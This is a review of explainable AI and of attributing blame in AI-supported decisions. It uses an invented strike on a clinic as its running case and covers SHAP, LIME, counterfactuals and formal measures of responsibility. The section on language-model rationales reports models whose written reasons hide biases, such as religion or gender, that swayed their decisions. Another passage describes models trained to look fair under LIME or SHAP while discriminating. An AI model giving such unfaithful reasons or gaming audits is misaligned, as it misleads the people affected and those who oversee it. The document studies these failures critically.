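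In four studies, Malle and colleagues found that people lowered their blame in response to mitigating facts as readily as they raised it in response to aggravating ones. This is encouraging for anyone designing explanations, because people who mainly wanted to blame should resist information that excuses someone. However, the participants had no stake in the events, and people who have lost relatives, or whose careers are at risk, may be less flexible.

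Other critics doubt that the steps come in a fixed order. *Blame, Cause, and Counterfactuals*, a reply co-written by Barbara Spellman, argues that blame may be a repeated process in which the judgements influence each other. *Explanation in Artificial Intelligence* (Miller, 2017), a survey of research on how people explain things, describes an experiment that supports this. In the experiment's scenario, only administrative assistants may take pens from a department's cupboard, but a professor and an assistant each take one, and the pens run out. People rated the professor's causal contribution more than three times as high as the assistant's. Most people therefore don't treat who contributed as a purely factual question, which is one reason to use formal measures of causal contribution.

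Judgements of intention also depend on how the question is worded. Miller describes an experiment in which a company chairman starts a programme for profit, knowing that it will harm the environment and not caring. When asked whether he harmed it intentionally, 82% of people said yes. When the programme helped the environment instead, 23% said he helped it intentionally. Malle and colleagues report that when people could choose among several descriptions of the harm, 86% chose "knowingly" and 1% chose "intentionally". An inquiry should therefore avoid yes-or-no questions about intention, especially in war, where commanders often foresee civilian deaths that they don't seek.

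Niemi and Young (2014), in *Blaming the Victim in the Case of Rape*, propose victim blaming as a possible exception to standard models. Lima and colleagues see a related danger in explainable AI. An explanation that tells a rejected applicant what would have changed the result can make it seem that she controlled it, and people may then hold her responsible. A list of who could have acted differently should therefore keep the choices of the people who made the decision separate from the circumstances of the person it affected.

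Most of this dispute is about the order in which people process evidence and how fairly they do it. Alicke's model also includes causation, intention and foresight, so the same facts belong in an explanation whichever side is right. Malle and colleagues admit that their list may be incomplete and can't yet be used to predict how much blame someone will receive.

### How people explain things to each other

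A team that knows which facts matter may still not know how to present them. Miller, who drew on more than 250 publications, criticizes most explainable AI research for relying on researchers' own intuitions about what makes a good explanation.

One of the survey's main findings is that everyday explanations are contrastive, meaning that people ask why one thing happened rather than another. Suppose someone asks why Elizabeth opened the door. "Because she was hot" explains why she didn't leave it closed, but not why she opened it instead of turning on the air conditioning, since being hot would explain either choice. The person asking often doesn't state the alternative, which philosophers call the foil. A good answer cites a difference between what happened and the foil, which usually takes far fewer facts than a complete causal history.

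The question "Why did the analyst approve the clinic?" can have several foils, depending on which alternative the asker has in mind. Someone who means "rather than reject it" wants the analyst's reasons. Someone who means "rather than ask for a newer picture" may need to hear about time pressure. Someone asking why the analyst was looking at this building rather than the one next door needs to know what the software detected. A technical explanation would answer only this last question.

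Philosophers disagree about whether every explanation is contrastive. Miller cites Van Bouwel and Weber, who think people sometimes just want to know how a fact came about, which calls for an unbroken causal chain. *Explaining Explanations in AI* (2018) reports the philosopher David-Hillel Ruben's view that traditional theories can handle contrasts. An investigator often needs the whole chain, so a team shouldn't store only the contrasts it expects people to ask about.

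People also explain an event by selecting from its causes. One story of a fatal car accident is only a few paragraphs long but contains over 20 events and 30 causes, of which people mention only a few. They prefer abnormal causes, so they say that the Challenger space shuttle exploded because of faulty seals and not because there was oxygen in the air. They also favour intentional acts, recent events and things that someone could control. In a story used in an experiment that Miller describes, Mr Bianchi gets home late and finds his wife unconscious, and she later dies. Traffic and other circumstances beyond his control had delayed him, and so had his decision to stop at a bar. When people imagined how things could have gone differently, they overwhelmingly removed the visit to the bar, wherever it came in the sequence.

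These habits keep explanations short, but in AI-supported decisions they all draw attention to the operator. The analyst's approval was intentional, within the analyst's control and more recent than the imagery or the two-approval rule. An inquiry could therefore turn the analyst into a moral crumple zone without anyone meaning to. A fixed list of questions helps because someone has to fill in the causes that people normally skip.

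Miller adds that statistics are unsatisfying explanations unless a cause accompanies them. If a system is right nine times out of ten, that may be a reason to trust its flag, but it doesn't explain why the system flagged this building.

Explanation is also a social exchange, in which the speaker takes account of what the listener already believes. *Explainability Framework for Policy-Aware Autonomous Agents* (Merhout and Inclezan, 2026) applies Paul Grice's rules of conversation, which require speakers to be truthful, relevant and clear and to give neither too much information nor too little. The paper's program explains the shifts that software assigns to nurses. The software incurs penalty points when it breaks written policies. An understaffed shift adds five points plus one for each missing nurse, and splitting a nurse's days off adds three. When someone questions an assignment, the program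 looks for what would have gone wrong without it, such as a breach of policy. It can do this because the software contains the policies and their weights. A model that has learned to recognise military sites from pictures contains no such rules, so anyone explaining the choice of a target has to get them from the organisation.

People who explain decisions also have their own goals. Miller distinguishes explaining a decision from justifying it, since a justification argues that the decision was good and need not describe how anyone reached it. Miller also suggests that when the aim is to win someone's trust, a convincing explanation may sometimes be better than a more likely one. That would be bad for accountability, because a forum would be judging reasons that nobody acted on. The explanation should separate the reasons people had at the time from the arguments they put together later.

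### The required contents

The table below turns this research into eight questions. The first seven cover the steps of the path model, splitting the ability to prevent harm into what people knew and what alternatives they had. The last covers what happens after blame. According to Malle and colleagues, one purpose of blaming someone to their face is to repair the relationship through admission, apology or restitution.

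The answers lie in four places: the model (the trained software), the interface (what the operator saw and could do on the screen), the case file (the stored evidence about this decision) and the organisation (its rules, roles and training). The table needs some facts that the clinic story leaves out, so suppose that the building became a clinic only after a satellite took the picture. The screen showed the flag without the picture's date, but the date was in the case file. The analyst had to check the date, and the legal adviser had to check a list of protected sites, which did not yet include the clinic. Each had ten minutes.

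| Question | Where the answer lies | Answer for the clinic |
|---|---|---|
| What happened? | Case file | A strike hit a working clinic that the system had flagged as a military site. |
| Who contributed? | Model, case file and organisation | The system flagged the building, and the analyst and the adviser approved it. Other people supplied the old imagery and wrote the two-approval rule. |
| What did each person know, and what should they have known? | Interface, case file and organisation | Both saw the flag without a date. The analyst should have known the date, because it was in the file. The adviser checked the list and had no sign that it was incomplete. |
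| What alternatives did each person have? | Interface and organisation | Each could reject the target or ask for a newer picture. One rejection would not have stopped the strike, but a newer picture would have shown the clinic. |
| Which rule applied? | Organisation | The law of war protects clinics. The unit's own procedure required recent imagery and two approvals. |
| What reasons did people give? | Case file, and the model for what produced the flag | The analyst cited the flag, and the adviser cited the list. The flag came from military vehicles in the old picture. |
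| Who had the duty to check? | Organisation | The analyst had to check the date, and the adviser had to check the list. Nobody had to keep the list up to date. |
| What can be repaired? | Organisation and interface | The armed force can admit the error, compensate the victims and rebuild the clinic. It can also put the date on the screen and assign someone to update the list. |

The model supplies part of the answer to only two of the eight questions, so even a perfect technical explanation would leave the other six unanswered. The organisation appears in six rows, and it could write down much of what it has to supply, such as who must check what, before the system makes its first recommendation.

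These answers distinguish the analyst's case from the adviser's. The analyst had a duty to check the date and enough time to do it, so ignorance is a weak excuse, although the screen made the mistake easier by leaving out the date. The adviser did what the job required and couldn't have known that the list was incomplete. Whoever failed to put someone in charge of the list may deserve more blame than the adviser, despite having no vote on the strike.

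Banks and hospitals can use the same questions, but perhaps in a different order. When a missile hits a clinic, everyone can see that something went wrong. But a refused loan breaks no norm in itself, so the applicant needs to know the lending rule before she can tell whether she has anything to complain about.

### Making sense of what happened

Survivors may learn exactly who was to blame and still be unable to come to terms with the strike. Rebera, Lauwaert and Oimann (2025), in *Hidden Risks*, call this hermeneutic harm, the emotional pain people suffer when, for a long time, they cannot make sense of something that happened to them. It is a secondary harm, like trauma after a mugging.

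The account draws on psychological research into how people find meaning. People compare what happened with their expectations of how the world works and how others should treat them. When the two conflict, they revise either their understanding of the event or their expectations. If the conflict stays unresolved for a long time, it becomes painful in itself. When another person caused the event, victims usually look for that person's motives. Babalwa Mhlauli, whose father was tortured and murdered in apartheid South Africa, told the country's Truth and Reconciliation Commission that her family wanted to forgive but didn't know whom to forgive.

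Facts about blame would have helped Mhlauli, but hermeneutic harm can also occur when nobody is at fault and the software works as intended. Rebera and colleagues imagine a business owner whose bank refuses her a loan on the advice of an AI system. The bank sends her a huge data file that she can't read, and its technical staff can't tell her how particular parts of her application affected the result. Rebera and colleagues think explainable AI could help in cases like this, especially if it gives contrastive explanations in ordinary language.

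In another version, the bank manager invites her in, explains the refusal by referring to her application, answers her objections and suggests other kinds of credit. She may be able to make sense of the refusal even if she thinks the criteria are unfair. Part of the benefit comes from the manager's respect for her. Rebera and colleagues doubt that software can fully provide this, at least for now.

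The hardest cases that Rebera and colleagues consider involve machines that act without human approval. A self-driving car hits a pedestrian because it calculates that stopping would cause a pile-up. An autonomous weapon fires into a crowd to kill an enemy leader whom it has identified with low confidence, killing hundreds of people but not the leader. The injured pedestrian and the bereaved families might understand these calculations perfectly and still be unable to accept that a machine sacrificed them or their relatives for other goals. They conclude that explainable AI can reduce hermeneutic harm but can't eliminate it, even if engineers make every system transparent.

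The argument rests on invented cases, so it shows that AI can cause this harm, but not how often it does or whether an opaque bureaucracy causes less. Rebera and colleagues accept that many people would shrug off a rejected job application. A more serious problem is that, on their account, a story can help someone make sense of an event even if it is false, so long as it is coherent and fits the person's other beliefs. A comforting story could therefore protect whoever was at fault, and they warn that explanations designed to satisfy people psychologically could make manipulation easier. Officials should base what they tell survivors on the same eight answers that the inquiry uses, even if they choose different words and leave out technical detail.

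Rebera and colleagues also suggest setting up bodies that offer victims therapeutic, legal or financial support regardless of how the harm arose. After the clinic strike, this support could begin without waiting for an inquiry to decide who was to blame.

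## Checking what technical explanation methods supply

In the clinic example, the model contains parts of two of the eight required answers, and engineers use technical explanations to extract those parts. Zhang, An and colleagues (2025) report in *Human-Centered Explainability in Interactive Information Systems* that such explanations address six types of question (how, why, why not, what if, how to and what else), which do not include "who?".

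To make the methods easier to compare, suppose the model uses only two features of a building: vehicle traffic in the satellite picture and proximity to a military base. The system flags any building that the model scores at 0.6 or higher.

| Vehicle traffic | Near a base | Score |
|---|---|---|
| No | No | 0.2 |
| Yes | No | 0.5 |
| No | Yes | 0.4 |
| Yes | Yes | 0.9 |

The building that became a clinic had both features, so it scored 0.9. Traffic alone adds 0.3 to the score and proximity alone adds 0.2, but together they add 0.7. Most of the disagreement between methods comes from the extra 0.2 that the features add only in combination.

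### Readable models

A model this small needs no separate explanation, because anyone can look up the score in the table. Lundberg and Lee (2017), in *A Unified Approach to Interpreting Model Predictions*, observe that a simple model is its own best explanation. People can also read short decision trees and lists of rules directly, but only while these models stay small. Ribeiro, Singh and Guestrin (2016), in *Why Should I Trust You?*, point out that users can't be expected to understand a prediction when hundreds or thousands of features contribute to it, even if they can inspect every weight.

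A readable model also leaves its inputs unexplained. MYCIN, a medical program from the 1970s, had a rule that if an organism's gram stain was negative and its shape was coccus, there was strongly suggestive evidence that it was Neisseria. A doctor could read the rule, but it didn't show how the organism's shape had been established. *Counterfactual Explanations without Opening the Black Box* (Wachter, Mittelstadt and Russell, 2017) notes that early AI programs typically left such questions to people. The clinic table has the same limit. It starts from the entry "vehicle traffic: yes", which came from an out-of-date picture. In a real system, the entry would probably come from an image-recognition network that nobody can read.

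### Local surrogates

When nobody can read the model, a team can build a simpler one that imitates it around a single case. The best-known method of this kind is LIME, which Ribeiro and his co-authors introduced. It switches features of the case off at random to create variations, runs the original model on each, and gives more weight to variations that are close to the case. It then fits a simple model to the results, usually a weighted sum of a few features. Formally, LIME picks the simple model *g* that minimises

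L(f, g, π) + Ω(g)

where *f* is the original model, L measures how badly *g* reproduces its outputs near the case, π defines what counts as near, and Ω measures how complicated *g* is.

The clinic model has only four possible inputs, so we can calculate the best fit exactly. If all four count equally, the best sum is 0.15, plus 0.4 for traffic, plus 0.3 for proximity. This gives the clinic 0.85 instead of the true 0.9, because a sum can't represent the extra effect of having both features. If an input's weight instead halves with each feature switched off, traffic gets about 0.43 and proximity about 0.33. The two calculations use the same model and building, and differ only in how they define "near".

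LIME can still be useful to developers. Ribeiro and his co-authors examined a classifier that sorted online posts into Christianity and atheism with 94% accuracy on test data. LIME showed that it relied on words such as "Posting" and "Host", which have nothing to do with religion. "Posting" appeared in 22% of the training examples, and 99% of those were in the atheism class. People who saw only the accuracy figure would have trusted a classifier that was bound to fail on other data.

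The paper also describes what LIME can't explain. For pictures, the method greys out patches of pixels. If a model labels sepia photographs "retro", no patch accounts for the label, because the colour covers the whole picture. And if a model behaves in a complicated way even for inputs close to the case being explained, there may be no simple surrogate that imitates it accurately. Ribeiro and colleagues suggest estimating how well the surrogate fits and showing users the result. In the clinic example, that would mean reporting that the surrogate's score is off by 0.05.

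### Shapley values

LIME belongs to a family of methods called feature attribution, which give each input a share of the credit for the output. Lundberg and Lee wanted a principled way to set the shares, and took one from the theory of cooperative games, where Shapley values divide a team's winnings among its members. Their method is called SHAP. The share of feature *i* is

φᵢ = Σ [ |S|! (n − |S| − 1)! / n! ] × [ v(S ∪ {i}) − v(S) ]

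where *n* is the number of features and v(S) is the score when only the features in the set S are present. The sum runs over every set S that leaves out *i*, and |S| is the number of features in it. In words, we add the features one at a time in every possible order, note how much the score rises when feature *i* joins, and take the average.

With two features there are two orders, so each rise has a weight of ½:

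- Traffic: ½ × (0.5 − 0.2) + ½ × (0.9 − 0.4) = 0.4
- Proximity: ½ × (0.4 − 0.2) + ½ × (0.9 − 0.5) = 0.3

The shares sum to 0.7, the rise from 0.2 to 0.9. Lundberg and Lee prove that among methods that add up shares this way, only Shapley values have all three of these properties: the shares account for the whole score, a missing feature gets nothing, and a feature's share never falls when the model changes so that the feature contributes more.

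The proof assumes that someone has already decided what it means for a feature to be missing. Most models can't run with a blank input, so SHAP software fills in values from a background set of other cases. The calculation above in effect compared the clinic with a building that had neither feature. If the background set contained only buildings near bases and without traffic, removing "near a base" would change nothing. Proximity would get 0, and traffic would get 0.5, the rise from 0.4 to 0.9. Both results are correct, but they answer different contrastive questions. The first explains why the clinic scored higher than an ordinary building, and the second explains why it scored higher than its neighbours. Readers can't tell which question an explanation answers unless it includes the background set.

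Exact calculation also takes a lot of computation, because each additional feature doubles the number of sets. Twenty features produce more than a million sets, so SHAP software usually estimates the shares.

An inquiry would learn very little about the strike even from exact shares. The age of the picture isn't a feature, so it gets no share. The shares also don't show who set the threshold at 0.6. They would be the same with a threshold of 0.95, at which the system wouldn't have flagged this building. Nor do they show that the analyst had a duty to check the date. Engineers could make the picture's age a third feature, but its share would only show its effect on the score, not whose job it was to check the date.

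### Saliency maps

A saliency map is a feature attribution for images, displayed as a heatmap. The simplest kind shows how much a slight change to each pixel would change the model's score. Grad-CAM, a common alternative, uses one of the network's last layers and produces a coarser map.

A saliency map can look convincing without depending on the model. *Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps* (Adebayo, Gilmer and colleagues, 2018) tested for this by replacing a trained network's weights with random ones, layer by layer. This destroys what the network has learned, so a map that describes its learning should change. The simple pixel maps and Grad-CAM did change, but Guided Backpropagation and Guided Grad-CAM produced almost the same maps. Their output resembled that of an edge detector, a program that outlines shapes without using a trained model. With some other methods, the outline of a bird remained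 visible after the researchers had randomised much of the network, so a viewer could easily have taken the map for a real explanation.

A method that passes this test may still fail to show when the model is wrong. Chapagai, Gurtatta and Cambria (2026), in *Can saliency maps flag chest radiograph classifier errors at a new hospital?*, trained two networks on chest X-rays from one American hospital and tested them there, at another American hospital and at two hospitals in Hanoi. Between 47% and 66% of the networks' positive findings were wrong, depending on the network and the site. On a set of X-rays that radiologists had also marked, the peak of the Grad-CAM map fell in the right place for at most 57.5% of findings, compared with 88.8% for the radiologists.

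They then measured how strongly each map concentrated on the chest and tested whether this helped to identify wrong findings. Adding this measure to the network's confidence gave no meaningful improvement anywhere. In Hanoi, 57% of one network's positive findings were wrong. Keeping only the half with the highest confidence reduced this to 42%, while keeping the half with the most chest-centred maps reduced it to 50%. At the original hospital, selecting by map was slightly worse than keeping every finding. The approach did not work with LIME or SHAP either, and the methods often disagreed with each other.

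The study scored the maps automatically, so a radiologist examining them might notice errors that a measure of concentration misses. But the study shows that a sensible-looking map is weak evidence of a correct output. In the clinic example, a good map would have highlighted real vehicles in the picture, which would have made the analyst more confident even though the picture was old.

### Counterfactual explanations

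A counterfactual explanation states the smallest change in the inputs that would have changed the output. For an input *x*, Wachter and colleagues look for an altered input *x′* that minimises

λ (f(x′) − y′)² + d(x, x′)

Here f(x′) is the score of the altered input, *y′* is the target score, and *d* measures how far the altered input is from the real one. The software increases λ until the score is close enough to the target. As a first choice of *d*, the paper suggests dividing the change in each feature by that feature's typical variation and adding up the results. This tends to produce explanations that are easier to read because they change only a few features.

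The clinic's features are both yes or no, so the distance is the number of features changed, and the target is any score below 0.6. One answer is that the system would not have flagged the building if the picture had shown no vehicle traffic, since the score would have been 0.4. Another is that the system would not have flagged the building if it had been far from a base, since the score would have been 0.5. Both answers change one feature, so the formula ranks them equally. The first is more useful to an analyst, because traffic changes and a newer picture could show none.

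Unlike Shapley values, counterfactuals depend on the threshold. If the system flagged everything above 0.45, only the first counterfactual would work, and the explanation wouldn't mention the base. The base would still matter, since the score would have been 0.5 without it. Wachter and colleagues make the same point about discrimination. If changing an applicant's race would change the decision, the decision depended on race, but a counterfactual that leaves race unchanged doesn't show that race was irrelevant.

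Counterfactuals work less well on raw pictures. The smallest change that alters a network's label is often a set of tiny, scattered pixel adjustments that people can hardly see. Computer scientists study these as attacks on image classifiers. Such a change satisfies the formula, but an analyst learns nothing from it about vehicles or buildings. Wachter and colleagues therefore wanted more research before anyone relied on counterfactuals for images.

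### Similar examples

Case-based explanations support an output by showing earlier cases that resemble the current one. The software needs a measure of similarity and a store of past cases. An analyst might see three buildings with traffic near a base, together with what each turned out to be. If one was a false alarm caused by an old picture, the analyst might think to check the current picture's date. This gives case-based explanations an advantage over the other methods, but only if the store includes outcomes and dates.

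Two cases can look alike for reasons the model never used, so explaining a decision by pointing to similar cases doesn't show what produced the output unless the model itself decides by comparing cases. These examples can also expose the people in them, since a loan applicant who sees a similar customer's file learns about that customer.

People don't agree on whether they want examples. *Human-centered explanation does not fit all* (Ahn, Lin and colleagues, 2025) compared six styles of explanation, including two based on similar cases, in scenarios such as one in which a bank refuses Jane, aged 67, a loan to renovate her home. No style was best overall. How much people valued each one depended on the setting, their own characteristics and the mental effort it took. Participants rated explanations in written scenarios, so the results show what they liked and found understandable, not whether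 the explanations helped anyone judge a real decision.

### Written rationales from language models

Language models can give reasons for an answer in ordinary sentences, either as step-by-step reasoning beforehand or on request afterwards. This text reads like a reason explanation, but it is another output of the model, and researchers have to test whether it matches what drove the answer.

Arcuschin, Chanin and colleagues (2026), in *Biases in the Blind Spot*, tested seven language models that decided on job candidates, loans and university admissions. They made two versions of each application that differed in one respect, such as the applicant's gender, and looked for differences that consistently shifted decisions but rarely appeared in the written reasoning. One model received two loan applications that differed only in a sentence about religion. It approved one and rejected the other.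 It described the same debt-to-income ratio as an insurmountable concern in the rejection and as outweighed by good credit in the approval. Across 2,500 applications, that model approved members of minority religions 3.7 percentage points more often. When the change in religion altered the decision, the model's reasoning cited religion only 12.4% of the time.

All seven models had at least one hidden influence of this kind. The shifts were small, mostly between two and six percentage points, and the edits may sometimes have changed more than the researchers intended. In a check with planted biases, the method found 85% of those that the researchers had told a model to hide. The reasoning looked equally sensible whichever way the decision went, so an inquiry could not have detected the problem by reading a single rationale.

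Mayne, Kang and colleagues (2026), in *A Positive Case for Faithfulness*, are more optimistic. They reasoned that a faithful explanation should help someone predict what the model will do in similar cases. Other language models tried to predict the answers of 18 models, with and without seeing their explanations. The score is the share of the possible improvement that the explanations delivered:

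(accuracy with explanation − accuracy without) / (1 − accuracy without)

For example, if explanations raise accuracy from 80% to 84%, they provide a fifth of the possible improvement. Across the 18 models, the score ranged from 11% to 37%. A model's own explanations also helped more than those other models wrote for the same answer, even when the other models were stronger. A model's explanations therefore seem to contain some information about it that an outsider couldn't supply.

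However, between 5% and 15% of the explanations misled every predictor. In one moral dilemma, a car could continue straight and kill four men or swerve and kill four women. The model chose to continue, citing a principle of not taking active measures. When the researchers swapped the genders, it swerved into the men. A person who did this would have given a reason they didn't act on, and a forum needs to find that out.

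The two studies are compatible because a rationale can include the main factors well enough to improve predictions and still omit a small influence that matters a great deal morally. An auditor can learn something from rationales about how a model generally behaves, but an investigator who wants to know why it produced one output needs to rerun the case with the suspected factor changed.

*Does a model's stated reason for rejecting a candidate do any work?* (Rastogi, 2026) reports a test of this sort on small open models. The models chose among short profiles and said what a rejected one lacked. In about 32% of the specific complaints, the profile contained the supposedly missing fact. When a complaint was accurate, Rastogi added the missing fact to the profile. In one of three set-ups, this changed the choice more often than adding an irrelevant sentence did, but it did not clearly do so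 in the other two.

Larger models may explain their own answers more faithfully. *An Empirical Study of Counterfactual Self-Explanations in LLMs* (2026) tested whether models could propose an edit that would change their own answer. The success rate rose by 12 percentage points with each doubling in model size. Mayne and colleagues also found that explanations improved with size in two families of open models, but they saw no clear trend among commercial models, so a team can't assume that a newer model's rationales are faithful.

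A rationale can also be true but incomplete. Arunkumar (2026), in *Right Reason, Wrong Advice*, had 20 language models explain refusals under fixed written rules. One family was refused public housing because they had too many assets and owned a suitable home, either of which was enough to exclude them. The explanation mentioned only the assets. If the family had reduced their assets and reapplied, they would have been refused again. Where several rules could apply, 37% of the explanations that gave one complete and correct reason had this fault. The strongest models did much better, but most still failed on many cases with four or more independent reasons. Checking whether the stated reasons were correct did not expose the problem, but asking a strong model whether acting on the explanation would change the result did. People running an inquiry could make the same mistake if they accept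 the first true reason they hear.

### Unfaithful, unstable and manipulated explanations

An explanation is faithful if it reports what drove the output. *Faithful Faithfulness Evaluations*, a 2026 case study of breast scans, applies this to images by requiring a map to mark every region that substantially influenced the output and no others. Because faithfulness concerns only the model, the Shapley shares for the clinic are perfectly faithful even though the system was wrong about the building.

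Martens, Shmueli and colleagues (2025), in *Beware of "Explanations" of AI*, list seven faults that explanations can have and illustrate them with credit decisions. An explanation is unfaithful if it cites stable employment when the model doesn't use it. It is unstable if the features it lists as important change when the software explains the same decision again. It is cherry-picked if it lists a higher income, a longer time in her job and a smaller request as changes that together would have got a woman the loan, but omits that being a man would have been enough. Explanations can also be irrelevant, incoherent or unnecessary, or reveal private or commercial information.

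Some instability comes from random sampling. Fixing the random seed removes it, which makes the answer repeatable but no more accurate. Other instability comes from choices that look like routine data preparation. *When Feature Representation Changes Local Explanations* (2026) cites evidence that grouping ages into bands can shift SHAP's results even when the trained model stays the same. *Beyond Post-hoc Explanation* (2026) argues that instability is unavoidable when a simple model stands in for a complex one. That seems too strong as a general claim, since the clinic's Shapley shares are exact once someone has fixed the background set. But the paper is right that a person who challenges a LIME or SHAP explanation is challenging an approximation, and the organisation can reply that the real model worked differently.

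Organisations can exploit this freedom. Martens and his co-authors imagine a carmaker that attributes its autonomous vehicle's crash to bad roads and human error, perhaps truthfully, without mentioning that the brakes responded late. They warn that explanations can create an "illusion of accountability", in which nobody properly examines the real reasons for a decision. Their examples are invented, so they don't show how often this happens, but an organisation that might be at fault has an obvious incentive to choose an explanation that leaves out its own failings.

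*Local Additive Feature Attribution* (2026), a mathematical survey, describes two more ways to cheat, both technical. Someone can make a slight change to a picture that barely affects the model's output but completely changes the saliency map. A developer can also train a model that discriminates against real applicants but looks fair under LIME or SHAP. This works because both methods run the model on artificial combinations of features that no real applicant would have, and the developer can make the model behave fairly on those. An investigator who suspects such a trick needs access to the model and to real cases, because the explanations will look normal.

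### How the methods compare with the required contents

The table below marks each method on the assumption that its explanation is faithful. LIME, Shapley values and saliency maps share a column because they are all feature attributions.

| Question | Readable model | Feature attribution | Counterfactual explanation | Similar examples | Written rationale |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| What happened? | No | No | No | No | No |
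| Who contributed? | Partly | Partly | Partly | No | Partly |
| What did each person know, and what should they have known? | No | No | No | No | No |
| What alternatives did each person have? | No | No | No | No | No |
| Which rule applied? | Partly, if it contains the organisation's rules | No | No | No | Partly, if the model received the rules |
| What reasons did people give? | Partly | Partly | Partly | Only if the model decides by comparing cases | Partly |
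| Who had the duty to check? | No | No | No | No | No |
| What can be repaired? | Partly | No | Partly | No | Partly |

No method fully answers any of the questions. The methods address contributors and reasons only for the software, by showing which inputs led to the flag. Those marked for repair mainly help someone like a loan applicant, who may be able to change an input and apply again, but they don't help the survivors of a strike.

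Two of the "No" entries need explaining. A counterfactual explanation describes alternative buildings, but the question is what the analyst could have done. An explanation on the analyst's screen would be relevant to what the analyst knew. But to establish that, an inquiry needs a record of what the screen displayed and when, which no explanation method produces.

In the clinic case, if the readable model were accurate enough, it would be the best choice, with the date of the picture shown beside the score. If the team needed a more complex model, a counterfactual about the traffic would give the analyst something to check, and the team could keep Shapley values for the developers. In either case, traffic's 0.4 is a share of the score and shouldn't be read as a share of the responsibility, since the calculation doesn't include the people who approved the strike.

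## Calculating causal responsibility and blame

Shapley values divide a model's score among its inputs. Some computer scientists use similar mathematics to calculate how much each person or machine contributed to an outcome, and how much blame each deserves. An inquiry could use these numbers to check whether it has been too quick to blame the person using the AI system. It would first need a model of the whole decision, including the people involved.

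### Structural causal models

A structural causal model describes a situation with variables and equations. Background facts give some variables their values, and each equation states how another variable depends on the rest. For the clinic, let *S*, *A* and *L* equal 1 if the system, the analyst and the legal adviser approve the target, and 0 if they reject it. Let *C* equal 1 if the building is a clinic. Two rules complete the model:

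- The strike goes ahead if S + A + L is at least 2.
- The strike hits a clinic if it goes ahead and C = 1.

To find out what would have happened otherwise, we set a variable to a new value, ignore whatever normally determines it, and recalculate everything that depends on it. If we set *A* to 0, the other two approvals still add up to 2 and the strike goes ahead.

The simplest test of causation, which lawyers call the but-for test, therefore fails here. It treats an act as a cause only if the harm would not have occurred without it, and no single approval meets that condition. Chockler and Halpern (2004), in *Responsibility and Blame*, describe the same problem in an election won 11–0. No voter could have changed the result alone, but it would be strange to conclude that nobody's vote helped to cause it. They use a definition by Halpern and Judea Pearl under which, roughly, an approval is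 a cause if the other variables could be changed so that the strike would go ahead with that approval and not without it.

### Degree of responsibility

Chockler and Halpern's degree of responsibility measures how close the outcome came to depending on one agent. It equals

1 / (k + 1)

where *k* is the fewest other changes needed before the outcome depends on that agent. Anyone who isn't a cause gets 0. In the 11–0 election, five other voters would have to switch before one vote became decisive, so each voter's degree of responsibility is 1/6. If the candidate had won 6–5, each of the six would have had a responsibility of 1.

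In the clinic case, one other approval has to become a rejection before the analyst's vote decides the outcome, so *k* is 1 and the analyst's responsibility is 1/2. The adviser and the system each have a responsibility of 1/2 for the same reason.

This assumes that the three votes are independent. Suppose the analyst always copies the system, so that A = S. If the system had not flagged the target, the analyst would have rejected it too, and the adviser's approval alone would not have been enough for a strike. The system's responsibility therefore rises to 1. The analyst and the adviser stay at 1/2, because either could have rejected the target without stopping the strike. So an inquiry can't calculate the system's responsibility without knowing how often the analyst disagreed with it in the past.

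An analyst who copies the system gets the same score as one who studied the case, which seems odd because many people would think copying is worse. Software can't deserve blame, so the system's score of 1 is a reason for the inquiry to look more closely at whoever built, bought and configured it.

Responsibility depends on the approval rule as well as the votes. If the strike had needed all three approvals, any one rejection would have stopped it, so each approver would have had a responsibility of 1.

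### Degree of blame

The degree of responsibility uses all the facts, including those that the agent didn't know. For blame, Chockler and Halpern go back to the moment before the act. They list the situations that the agent considered possible, calculate the agent's responsibility in each, and weight it by the probability the agent gave to that situation:

blame = Σ Pr(situation) × responsibility in that situation

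They illustrate the difference with a firing squad of ten marksmen. Only one has live bullets, and nobody knows which one. That marksman has a responsibility of 1 for the prisoner's death and the others have 0, but if each thinks all ten are equally likely to have the bullets, each has a degree of blame of 1/10.

Suppose the analyst expected the system and the adviser to approve, and thought there was a 5% chance that the building was a clinic. If it was one, the analyst's responsibility for hitting a clinic would be 1/2. If it wasn't, no clinic would be hit and the responsibility would be 0. The analyst's blame is

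0.05 × 1/2 + 0.95 × 0 = 0.025

Now suppose the display had shown the age of the imagery, and this had raised the analyst's estimate to 40%. If the analyst had still approved the target, their degree of blame would have been 0.40 × 1/2 = 0.20. The votes and the result are the same as before, but the blame is eight times as high because this explanation changed what we can expect the analyst to know.

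An explanation can also lower blame. If the screen had shown a picture taken that morning and the analyst's estimate had fallen to 1%, the blame would have been 0.005. However, a convincing but uninformative explanation, such as a neat saliency map, could lower the estimate too. If an inquiry calculated blame only from what the analyst believed, a misleading display or carelessness would reduce the analyst's blame.

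Chockler and Halpern illustrate this problem with a doctor whose patient dies from a drug that is dangerous for people with high blood pressure. The doctor didn't know about the danger, so the degree of blame is 0 when calculated from the doctor's actual beliefs. A lawyer could argue that the danger was well documented and that the doctor should have checked the patient's blood pressure. The degree of blame is high when calculated from the beliefs the doctor would have had after doing so. The formula works with either set of beliefs, so someone has to argue for which set to use.

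In the clinic case, the date was in the file and the analyst was required to check it. An inquiry could therefore use 40% for the analyst, giving a blame of 0.20, even though the screen left out the date. The adviser's job was to check the list of protected sites, and nothing in the list suggested a clinic. If the adviser also started at 5%, their blame stays at 0.025. So two people with the same vote and the same degree of responsibility can deserve very different amounts of blame.

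A third option is to use what people knew afterwards. Everyone now knows that the building was a clinic, so that has probability 1 and both people score 0.5. Chockler and Halpern note that different legal theories have used each of the three sets of beliefs.

### Rules that divide a fixed total

The three degrees of responsibility in the clinic case can add up to 1.5 because they aren't shares of a total. An organisation that wants to divide a compensation bill needs shares that add up to the whole, which Shapley values provide. If we add the approvals one at a time, the strike becomes possible when the second one arrives. Each of the three comes second in a third of the possible orders, so each approval gets a share of 1/3.

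Shapley shares lose some information. If the strike had needed all three approvals, each participant would have come last in a third of the orders and would still have received 1/3. The degree of responsibility, however, doubles when everyone gains a veto.

*On Blame Attribution for Accountable Multi-Agent Sequential Decision Making* (Triantafyllou, Singla and Radanovic, 2021) compares five rules for assigning blame to agents who make a series of decisions together. The rules start from the gap between the group's result and the best result it could have achieved, and consider how much of that gap each subset of agents could have closed while the others behaved as they did. In the clinic example, the gap is one wrongful strike. Any two participants could have closed it together, but nobody could have closed it alone. The five rules give the following results for this case.

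| Rule | Basis of each share | Share for each participant | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Marginal contribution | What the agent could have improved alone | 0 | 0 |
| Max-efficient rationality | The most blame possible without giving any subset more than it could have improved | 0 | 0 |
| Shapley value | The agent's average added improvement over all orders of joining | 1/3 | 1 |
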